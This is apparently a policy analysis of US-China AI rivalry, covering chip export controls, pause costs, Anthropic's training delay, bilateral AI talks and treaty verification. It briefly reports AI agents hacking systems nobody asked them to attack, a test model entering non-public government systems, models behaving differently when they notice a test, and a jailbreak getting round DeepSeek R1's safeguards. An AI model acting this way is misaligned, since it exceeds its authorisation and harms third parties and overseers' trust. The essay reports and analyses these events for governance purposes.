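Chinese executives say the controls hurt. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is one of the main limits on their progress and blame the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Companies that want to buy chips have a reason to complain, but their complaint contradicts their government's position that the controls are futile, which makes it more believable.

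The effect of the export controls on Chinese models is harder to measure, because nobody knows how good those models would be if China had been free to buy chips since 2022. China's average lag has changed little since 2023, so the controls have not widened the American lead, but they may have prevented China from catching up. The strongest evidence for this is that Chinese companies came close with much less compute, which suggests they might have caught up with equal compute.

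The November rule may provide a better test of Anthropic's explanation. If Chinese companies have depended heavily on rented chips, their models should fall further behind during 2027. A lag of more than nine months by the end of that year would support the explanation, while a lag still near six months would suggest that efficiency or other leaks matter more. American companies are also making distillation harder, which will complicate the test.

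### Buying time or building a competitor

Opponents say the controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese AI company that could buy Nvidia's chips would probably choose them over Huawei's, which are slower and have less mature software. If it can't, it has to buy from Huawei and help fix these problems. Over ten years, this could create a Chinese chip industry that America can no longer restrict.

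Anthropic answers that China was already trying to build its own chip industry. Beijing launched Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing, and a national fund for chipmakers years before the controls began. Despite that money, according to the analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, half the 2026 figure. China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and can't make enough high-bandwidth memory.

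These figures show that China is far behind, but they don't rule out that the controls have sped up its progress. Huawei's share depends on Nvidia's growth as well as its own. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year while Huawei's share halved, Huawei would still be making 50 per cent more computing power than the year before. A comparison with Nvidia can't settle whether Huawei would have grown more slowly without the controls.

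People who expect AGI soon have a much better case for strict chip controls than people who don't, because building a complete chip industry takes a decade or more. If AI can automate its own research by 2028, China's chip industry will probably not be ready in time, and the controls will have worked when they mattered most. If that takes until 2040, the United States may have given up its hold on China's chip supply for a few years' advantage.

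The controls also affect trust, because a government that sees them as an attempt to strangle its industry will be suspicious of any American proposal to limit AI for safety. Distrust did not prevent Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen three days after BIS published the November rule, but that was not a hard test, since the leaders gave up very little there.

Export controls can even help negotiations if Washington is willing to relax them, because it can offer to lift a ban but can't recover chips already sold. Amodei wants to talk to China about safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would mean asking Beijing to limit its AI without offering what it most wants in return. He may think chips are too dangerous to trade. If so, the controls serve to build a lead, and Washington will need to offer China something else.

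Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and firm enforcement, and predicts that policy will fall somewhere in between. This middle course may have the drawbacks of both. Controls strict enough to anger Beijing but loose enough to let American chips through would give China a reason to build its own chips while it continued to train AI on American ones.

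### What a lone pause would cost

A country that restrains its AI development alone uses up its lead. Aaron Scher and colleagues, who have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is close to the measured gap between American and Chinese companies, which is what we would expect if Chinese companies kept advancing at the American pace.

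Followers learn from leaders, and in one model described earlier the follower needed 12 months to catch up. The table below shows how much of a six-month American lead would remain if every American company paused, assuming that China advances at a steady rate.

| Length of pause | If China needs 6 months to catch up | If it needs 9 months | If it needs 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.6 months ahead | 5.1 months ahead | 5.3 months ahead |
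| 3 months | 3 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 2 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | 2 months behind | Level |

If the United States fell behind China in models by pausing development, it would still have several times as much compute, and its companies could keep building data centres and studying safety during the pause. It might regain the lead within a year of resuming. Being overtaken would be a disaster in itself only if a few months' lead could be decisive.

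The bigger problem is that six months may be too short to solve anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, or making AI reliably do what people intend, would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years are necessary. Both estimates are longer than the United States has if it acts alone.

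### Whether others would follow

Lifland still wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, because he thinks a pause would show China that the Americans are serious and so help bring about an international slowdown. If Beijing refused and seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks America should resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to Amodei's milder plan and sides with Trump's view that winning comes first.

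In the history of arms control, rivals have only sometimes matched one country's restraint. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a convention banning them three years later, then secretly expanded its own programme. In both cases the Americans gave up weapons they thought they could do without. Frontier AI is worth far more to the United States than those weapons were, so a pause would be a stronger signal but also a much greater sacrifice.

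In a comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley considers when a company should unilaterally stop building advanced AI. He imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor does. If no other company stops, stopping lowers the chance from 80 to 60 per cent. If a general slowdown would raise it to 95 per cent, the company should stop if it thinks there is at least a 57 per cent chance that the others will too. The same calculation applies to a government, and the result depends heavily on its belief that its own AI is safer than its rival's.

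### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down AI progress. AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them almost like employees, and that democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress and then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did.

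On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to details quoted by StanislavKrym, the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

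Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to better models continued. Some readers also wondered whether Anthropic would have paused at that point anyway. Outsiders can't tell, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the company.

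Another of Anthropic's steps may matter more. Amodei wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to help build its successors until a waiting period of 60 to 90 days had passed. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days. Lifland gives these median estimates for how long such waits would postpone two milestones, if companies kept to them throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research:

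| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait would cut substantially into the American lead over China if only Americans observed it. Two months is a third of the present lead, and five months is most of it. Chinese companies would slow down too, since they learn from American models, but probably not as much. The six-week delay hardly slows American AI, so it would barely reduce the lead.

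### Rules a leader can afford

Some safety rules reduce a country's lead little or not at all. The clearest example is the security requirement in Amodei's proposed law, under which companies would have to protect their model weights and test their defences against intruders. This would slow some work, but it would also make it harder for China to steal the results, so even a leading country that wanted only to win should adopt it.

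Reporting serious accidents is almost no burden on a company, and having evaluators inside the company is a small one unless they find a problem. California, New York and Illinois have already passed transparency laws, with Anthropic's support, and American companies have stayed ahead. This is weak evidence that such rules don't threaten their lead, because the laws are new and require little.

Mandatory tests take longer. Amodei compares them to the Federal Aviation Administration's checks on aircraft. An approved third party would test each model above a certain amount of compute for its skill at hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, and for the risk that people might lose control of it. The government could block a model that failed. If the tests ran while a company was finishing a model, they might add a few weeks. A blocked model could be delayed much longer, but that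 is the rule's purpose, because a system that nobody could control would not give the country a useful lead.

A rule on release also affects the race less than a rule on training, because an American company that holds back a finished model can still use it for research, and the government can still use it for defence. The United States keeps its lead, but the dangers of using the model inside the company remain. To reduce those dangers, a government has to limit training or internal use, which would do more to weaken the country's lead.

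### China's rules at home

China adopted binding national rules for generative AI before the United States, without asking Washington to do the same. Its Interim Measures of August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

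These rules do not seem to have been ruinous. Since they took effect, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, though Chinese companies might have moved faster without the rules. This record supports the view that a country can regulate its AI companies and stay near the frontier.

However, the measures are a poor example of restraint for the sake of safety. Much of the assessment concerns political content, which the party would want to control even without a rival. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they do not limit how powerful a model may be or how a company may use it to build the next one.

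Anthropic notes that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites a CAISI finding that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Both sources are American and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can repeat such a test on it.

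Beijing could fairly easily go further, because its regulators already examine models before the public can use them. They could add tests for hacking or biological weapons, which would delay each model by perhaps a few weeks. These tests would be more important for models with open weights, because a company can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 was the company's own decision.

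## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a way of warning each other about serious incidents, and to keep people involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons or launch a major military operation. They had not agreed to limit the AI that either country might build. Most of what the public knows comes from short official summaries and from Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States.

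### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024) reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". But it produced no joint statement, joint project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

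Washington and Beijing published separate accounts of their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found "very limited consensus" in the Chinese account. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame a mismatch between political and technical delegates, and want future delegations to include both senior officials and real experts.

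Six months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the main result of the Biden years. Both governments published it in nearly the same words, so it is the clearest understanding about AI that they have reached. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not.

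The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyse warning data or recommend targets. A wider rule would have been hard to agree on, because experts in both countries see uses for AI in nuclear command and communications. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the view that a complete ban there is unrealistic. The statement also had no means of checking compliance, and Biden left office nine weeks later.

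### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments then went more than two years without an official conversation on AI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS wrote in September 2026. By the spring of 2026 they had a new reason to talk, because AI had become much better at hacking. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. It expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

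Bessent was the first to announce the result of the visit. On 14 May he said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that Washington could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Semafor reported that he wanted best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

China confirmed the agreement five days later. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. He called the countries "two leading AI powers" that should promote AI's development and improve its governance for the good of the world. Guo described the dialogue as cooperation between equals, whereas Bessent had described it as a safety measure that the stronger country was in a position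 to take.

The two governments' accounts of the whole summit differ in the same way. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) writes that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". This ambiguity was harmless while the two sides had only agreed to talk, but it would be dangerous in an agreement about what each may build.

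### Conditions for the talks

Both governments spent the summer deciding what the talks should cover. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. In late August China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post that many observers took as a list of Beijing's conditions. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the post at length.

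The post first asked the two countries to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. This would let China discuss dangerous models without accepting export controls as a safety measure. The post also demanded that the United States prove, including through outside audits, that any rules applied equally to American companies. Beijing appeared willing to consider joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. Such steps would go much further than anything the two governments have since announced.

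American officials had floated a more modest idea, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. They suggested asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. On 8 September, Bessent ruled out a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

The think tank proposed five outcomes for the September talks: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a genuine threat, a working group on slowing AI development, a promise to publish safety research, and a presidential statement on loss of control. The governments agreed to the emergency channel and to another round of talks. They announced nothing on the other four proposals.

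### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China have held at least one working session of their AI dialogue, as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic talks. It was the first only under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Bessent used the meetings to work on the warning channel.

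Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Both governments then published short texts on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
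| Next session | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said Xi had accepted the new name for the technology, but the Chinese text kept the old one. The published passages do not mention loss of control, though an American reader could easily think the talks were about superintelligence in the strict sense.

The two armed forces may get a separate channel. The governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, but the one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an armed drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, officers would probably want to use the military channel. Neither government has explained how that channel would work with the one for AI incidents.

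Xi said during the visit that the two countries could work together to guard against the misuse of AI. A few days later, his government called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump accepted the warning channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

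### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts.

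China's state news agency covered the same speech more briefly. Its report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue and its aim of preventing misunderstandings, but leaves out the exchange of testing practices, the alert channel and Bessent's warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. The public evidence for the testing exchange comes from the American side, though the omission doesn't show that Beijing rejects it.

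Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI to CNBC in more than one way. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person's involvement.

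These descriptions would lead to very different rules. If a person had to take part in every military decision, both countries would have to change the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. If a person only had to take part in the decision to launch a major operation, almost nothing would change, because people in government already make those decisions. Under that second rule, a general could order an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

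*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. The understanding may be broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons, but its wording is much less certain.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date as of 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington might count the presidents' meeting there as the next exchange. But that meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and American farmers, which would have left little time to compare safety tests.

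### What the arrangements leave open

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the warning channel, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about this if the channel covered any escape from a test, but not if it covered only incidents that caused damage in the other country, in which case Beijing would have learned of the escape from the news.

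The channel would matter most if a model from one country accidentally broke into the other's networks. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, but only if the other government believed it. A country that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to blame a runaway model. To tell an accident from a deliberate attack, the victim would need evidence such as the model's activity logs, and the governments have not announced any duty to share it.

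Private companies build most of these models. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* lists this among the differences between AI diplomacy and arms control. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that an American company hasn't reported, so the channel will work only as well as each country's rules for reporting incidents at home.

Exchanging testing practices poses a different problem. The Center for American Progress says the Trump administration has been running a secret system, officially called a "voluntary framework", that amounts to licensing for American frontier models. Members of Congress and outside groups have demanded that the administration publish it. If the administration explained its tests to Chinese officials, it might give a rival information it has refused to give the American public.

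A rival could also learn from detailed test results which attacks a model is good at. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that the two sides might start by sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive. They could, for example, compare methods for detecting when a model behaves differently because it has noticed a test. Such an exchange could make both countries' models safer, but neither country could use it to check what the other was building.

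Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the United States and China each need bodies that can evaluate models, define risk thresholds and speak with authority. Finance and trade officials can get a president's attention, and they have good reason to worry about attacks on banks. But they don't test models, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

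No agreement that either government has announced limits the power of a model, the compute used to train it, or the use of AI to build more AI. Neither government has agreed to inspections. Either country could train a far more dangerous model in secret without breaking any of these agreements.

### Why talks advanced as rivalry grew

The November chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Bessent sees no contradiction between competing with China and talking to it. In May he said talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and after Shenzhen he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

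The talks also cover dangers that both governments want to avoid, such as criminals using AI to attack their banks, or one government mistaking the other's runaway model for an act of war. Competition makes the second danger worse because a government that suspects its rival is more likely to interpret an accident as an attack. Chip restrictions are different because they concern the two countries' relative strength, so one country's gain is the other's loss.

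China's leaders have their own reasons to talk. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from a Chinese company. Through talks, Beijing could at least learn what Washington is doing about that risk. Talks also give China the standing of an equal. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted the talks because it feared falling behind. They expected tighter controls despite the talks, and restrictions followed in November.

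Both presidents also wanted to protect their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. An AI dialogue let them announce progress without settling the dispute over chips. Bessent said that relations between the countries now depend on the relationship between the two men, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This dependence on the two leaders helps explain how the talks restarted so quickly, but it is also a weakness because both will eventually leave office.

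Experts disagree about whether chip controls belong in the AI talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out, so that officials can exchange technical advice without negotiating. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in the same article, thinks that publicly accusing China of achieving its progress through theft will make technical talks harder.

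A warning channel should keep working during a trade dispute, so keeping the subjects separate is the better choice there. Separating them would be a poor basis for negotiating limits on frontier models, because looser chip controls are the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return.

### Unofficial talks

The Lima statement suggests that unofficial talks can influence official policy. Brookings and Tsinghua University brought together American and Chinese specialists to discuss AI and national security for five years before Biden and Xi met. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits these meetings with laying the groundwork for the two leaders' decision. The account is plausible because the specialists had discussed the subject long before the governments held official talks about AI, though Brookings has an interest in claiming credit.

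Unofficial meetings continued while official contact lapsed. In October 2025 participants in a dialogue on the digital economy concluded that AI poses risks "that no single country can address alone", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for official talks to resume. A month later Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

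Some meetings include both officials and outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing on 25 August, less than a month before the official session. Chinese agencies and think tanks took part, along with Americans from groups such as the Asia Society. AI was on the agenda, but the public summary doesn't show whether the participants' ideas reached the negotiators.

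Computer scientists have gone further than either government. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule would address the danger that now worries many American developers most. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September contain nothing like it.

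### First steps or free promises

Optimists see the arrangements as first steps like those that preceded arms control. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. The 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI incidents hotline cites the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. The Asia Society expects at least a year or two of work on several small arrangements, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology.

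Sceptics can point out that neither side has given anything up under the agreements. Neither government has cancelled a weapon, delayed a model or let in an inspector. Earlier communication channels also have a poor record, partly because Beijing has sometimes stayed silent to show its anger. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, for example, China's defence minister refused his American counterpart's call.

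Semafor reported that some sceptics think the dialogue could backfire. For example, both presidents might claim to be managing AI's dangers and then resist stronger measures. Trump approved a warning channel while opposing new guardrails, which fits that worry, though he also opposed guardrails before the talks.

A promise that requires no sacrifice can still be useful if both sides want to keep it. Neither country wants a war over a software failure, so a communication channel could help prevent one even without much trust. A limit on frontier models would require more trust because each side might gain by cheating. The September and November agreements are therefore reasonable first steps towards managing accidents, but weak evidence that either government is ready to slow down.

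Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the unresolved issues are mainly about trade, including tariff cuts and the future of the truce. Even modest progress on AI could be useful. If each government named an office to run its end of the warning channel and published a list of incidents it would report, the other could at least notice when a warning failed to arrive.

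## What a binding US-China limit would need

A binding limit on frontier AI would need a way for each government to find out whether the other was secretly building a more dangerous model, early enough to respond. The present dialogue doesn't provide one. Rivals faced the same problem when they tried to limit battleships and nuclear weapons, and their success depended largely on how much each could see without the other's help.

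### Four attempts at arms control

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for abolishing them. An international authority would own or control every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines, and its inspectors could go anywhere. The United States would scrap its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to destroy its bombs first and accept controls later.

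The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. The talks stalled within months.

Three later attempts produced treaties.

| Attempt | Rivalry | Balance of strength | Means of checking | Result |
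|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Mild between Britain and the United States, sharper between the United States and Japan | Britain and the United States equal, Japan at 60 per cent | Foreign observers could see the ships | Navies scrapped dozens of large warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Growing fast after a wartime alliance | American monopoly | Inspectors throughout the atomic industry | No agreement |
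| Partial test ban, 1963 | Intense, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis | United States well ahead in warheads | Each side could detect tests above ground from abroad | Testing moved underground |
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Intense but easing | Roughly equal | Satellites | Missile launchers frozen and missile defences limited, but warheads multiplied |

All three treaties limited things that were hard to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the naval powers needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to build up a navy in secret. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union also discussed banning underground nuclear tests, which are harder to detect from abroad. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, the Soviets offered no more than three,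 and the treaty left underground tests out.

Past arms treaties shifted competition to whatever they didn't limit. Navies built more large cruisers after the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleships. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after it than before. Satellites could show missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so both sides added warheads after the 1972 SALT I agreement. A limit on computing power could likewise push AI developers towards better algorithms.

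The United States and the Soviet Union did not need to be friendly or equally strong to agree on limits to their nuclear arms. In May 1972 American aircraft mined a North Vietnamese harbour that Soviet ships were using, and two weeks later Richard Nixon flew to Moscow to sign the agreements. But the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that unequal strength makes it harder to agree on who gives something up first. Under that plan, Moscow would have had to forgo the bomb in 1946 before Washington gave up its own. Beijing would face a milder version of that choice if AI development halted today, because American companies would keep the stronger models and about five times the compute.

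Four cases can't show how often arms races end in agreement. Three of these are famous because they worked, and many failed talks are forgotten. Negotiators also choose to limit what they can check, which makes visibility look more decisive than it is. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships before 1914, but the British minister Lord Haldane left Berlin in 1912 without a deal. No government in these cases was trying to limit something that private companies built mainly for civilian customers. The cases do show that bitter rivals can sometimes agree, and that agreement is easier when neither has to admit the other's inspectors.

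### Why inspection is hard to accept

Arms are expensive, so two rivals who each bought half as many could be equally safe and richer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do this because inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps the rival to attack, and often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

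A new way of checking compliance can matter more than goodwill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspection can range from 0, where the inspectors see nothing, to 100, where they see everything. If Washington needs at least 60 to be confident that China is complying, but anything above 40 would put Beijing in danger, they can't reach a deal even if both want one. If a better method lowered the level Washington needs to 30, any level between 30 and 40 would work.

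Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had particular reason to worry, because the inspectors who searched for its weapons also saw how Saddam Hussein protected himself. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that spies had worked on the inspection teams.

AI makes the problem worse because the same chips can do both civilian and military work, which Vaynman and Volpe find hard to tell apart. A data centre's owner can prove that it never trained a forbidden model only by accounting for everything its chips did, including any secret work. Inspectors could also learn how to steal a model, which would hurt the United States more while it is ahead. China may worry more about a complete register of its AI chips and their locations, because it would give an attacker a list of targets.

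Computers offer a way round this that battleships did not. Harack and colleagues describe how a country could prove that it had followed a rule without showing its data to the other:

1. A device in the data centre turns the data and code that the chips use into short codes, called cryptographic commitments, and sends them to the rival. The codes don't reveal the data, but nobody can later swap in different data without changing them.
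2. The owner later takes the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. The computers there check that the data matches the codes, then test whether the work broke any rules.
4. Only the result of the test leaves the building. The rival never sees the data, and the owner never sees the test.

Both sides would still have to inspect the hardware and keep watching it, in case some chips bypassed the device. But the inspectors would look at cables and boxes rather than military plans. In the example, this lowers the 60 without requiring Beijing to accept more than 40.

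### A treaty to halt the frontier

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a halt. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would put the United States and China on a two-member council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would check compliance.

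The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see the code and data and allow only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

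These limits are very strict. On Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum compute allowed, and Qwen3-Max about 15 times. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting compute instead. They set the maximum low because they don't know how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

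**Chips.** A limit on training is useless if a country can train in secret, so the draft requires owners to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored buildings. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register and would update it every 90 days. They would start with the largest sites, which are the easiest to find and could break the limit soonest.

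| Chips at one site (in H100s) | Time needed for 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering such sites |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except at the very largest sites, anyone who started a forbidden run on the first day would therefore have little or no time to finish it before the deadline for registering the site. The timetable is ambitious, though. Scher and colleagues also admit that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

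Inspectors would also follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre. This is feasible because few companies are involved in making the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on better AI chips and on methods for training one model across many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and be based in some high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

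**Inspection.** Inspectors would be present continuously at declared sites. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the owner had described it honestly. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. The host country would have to let inspectors into a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

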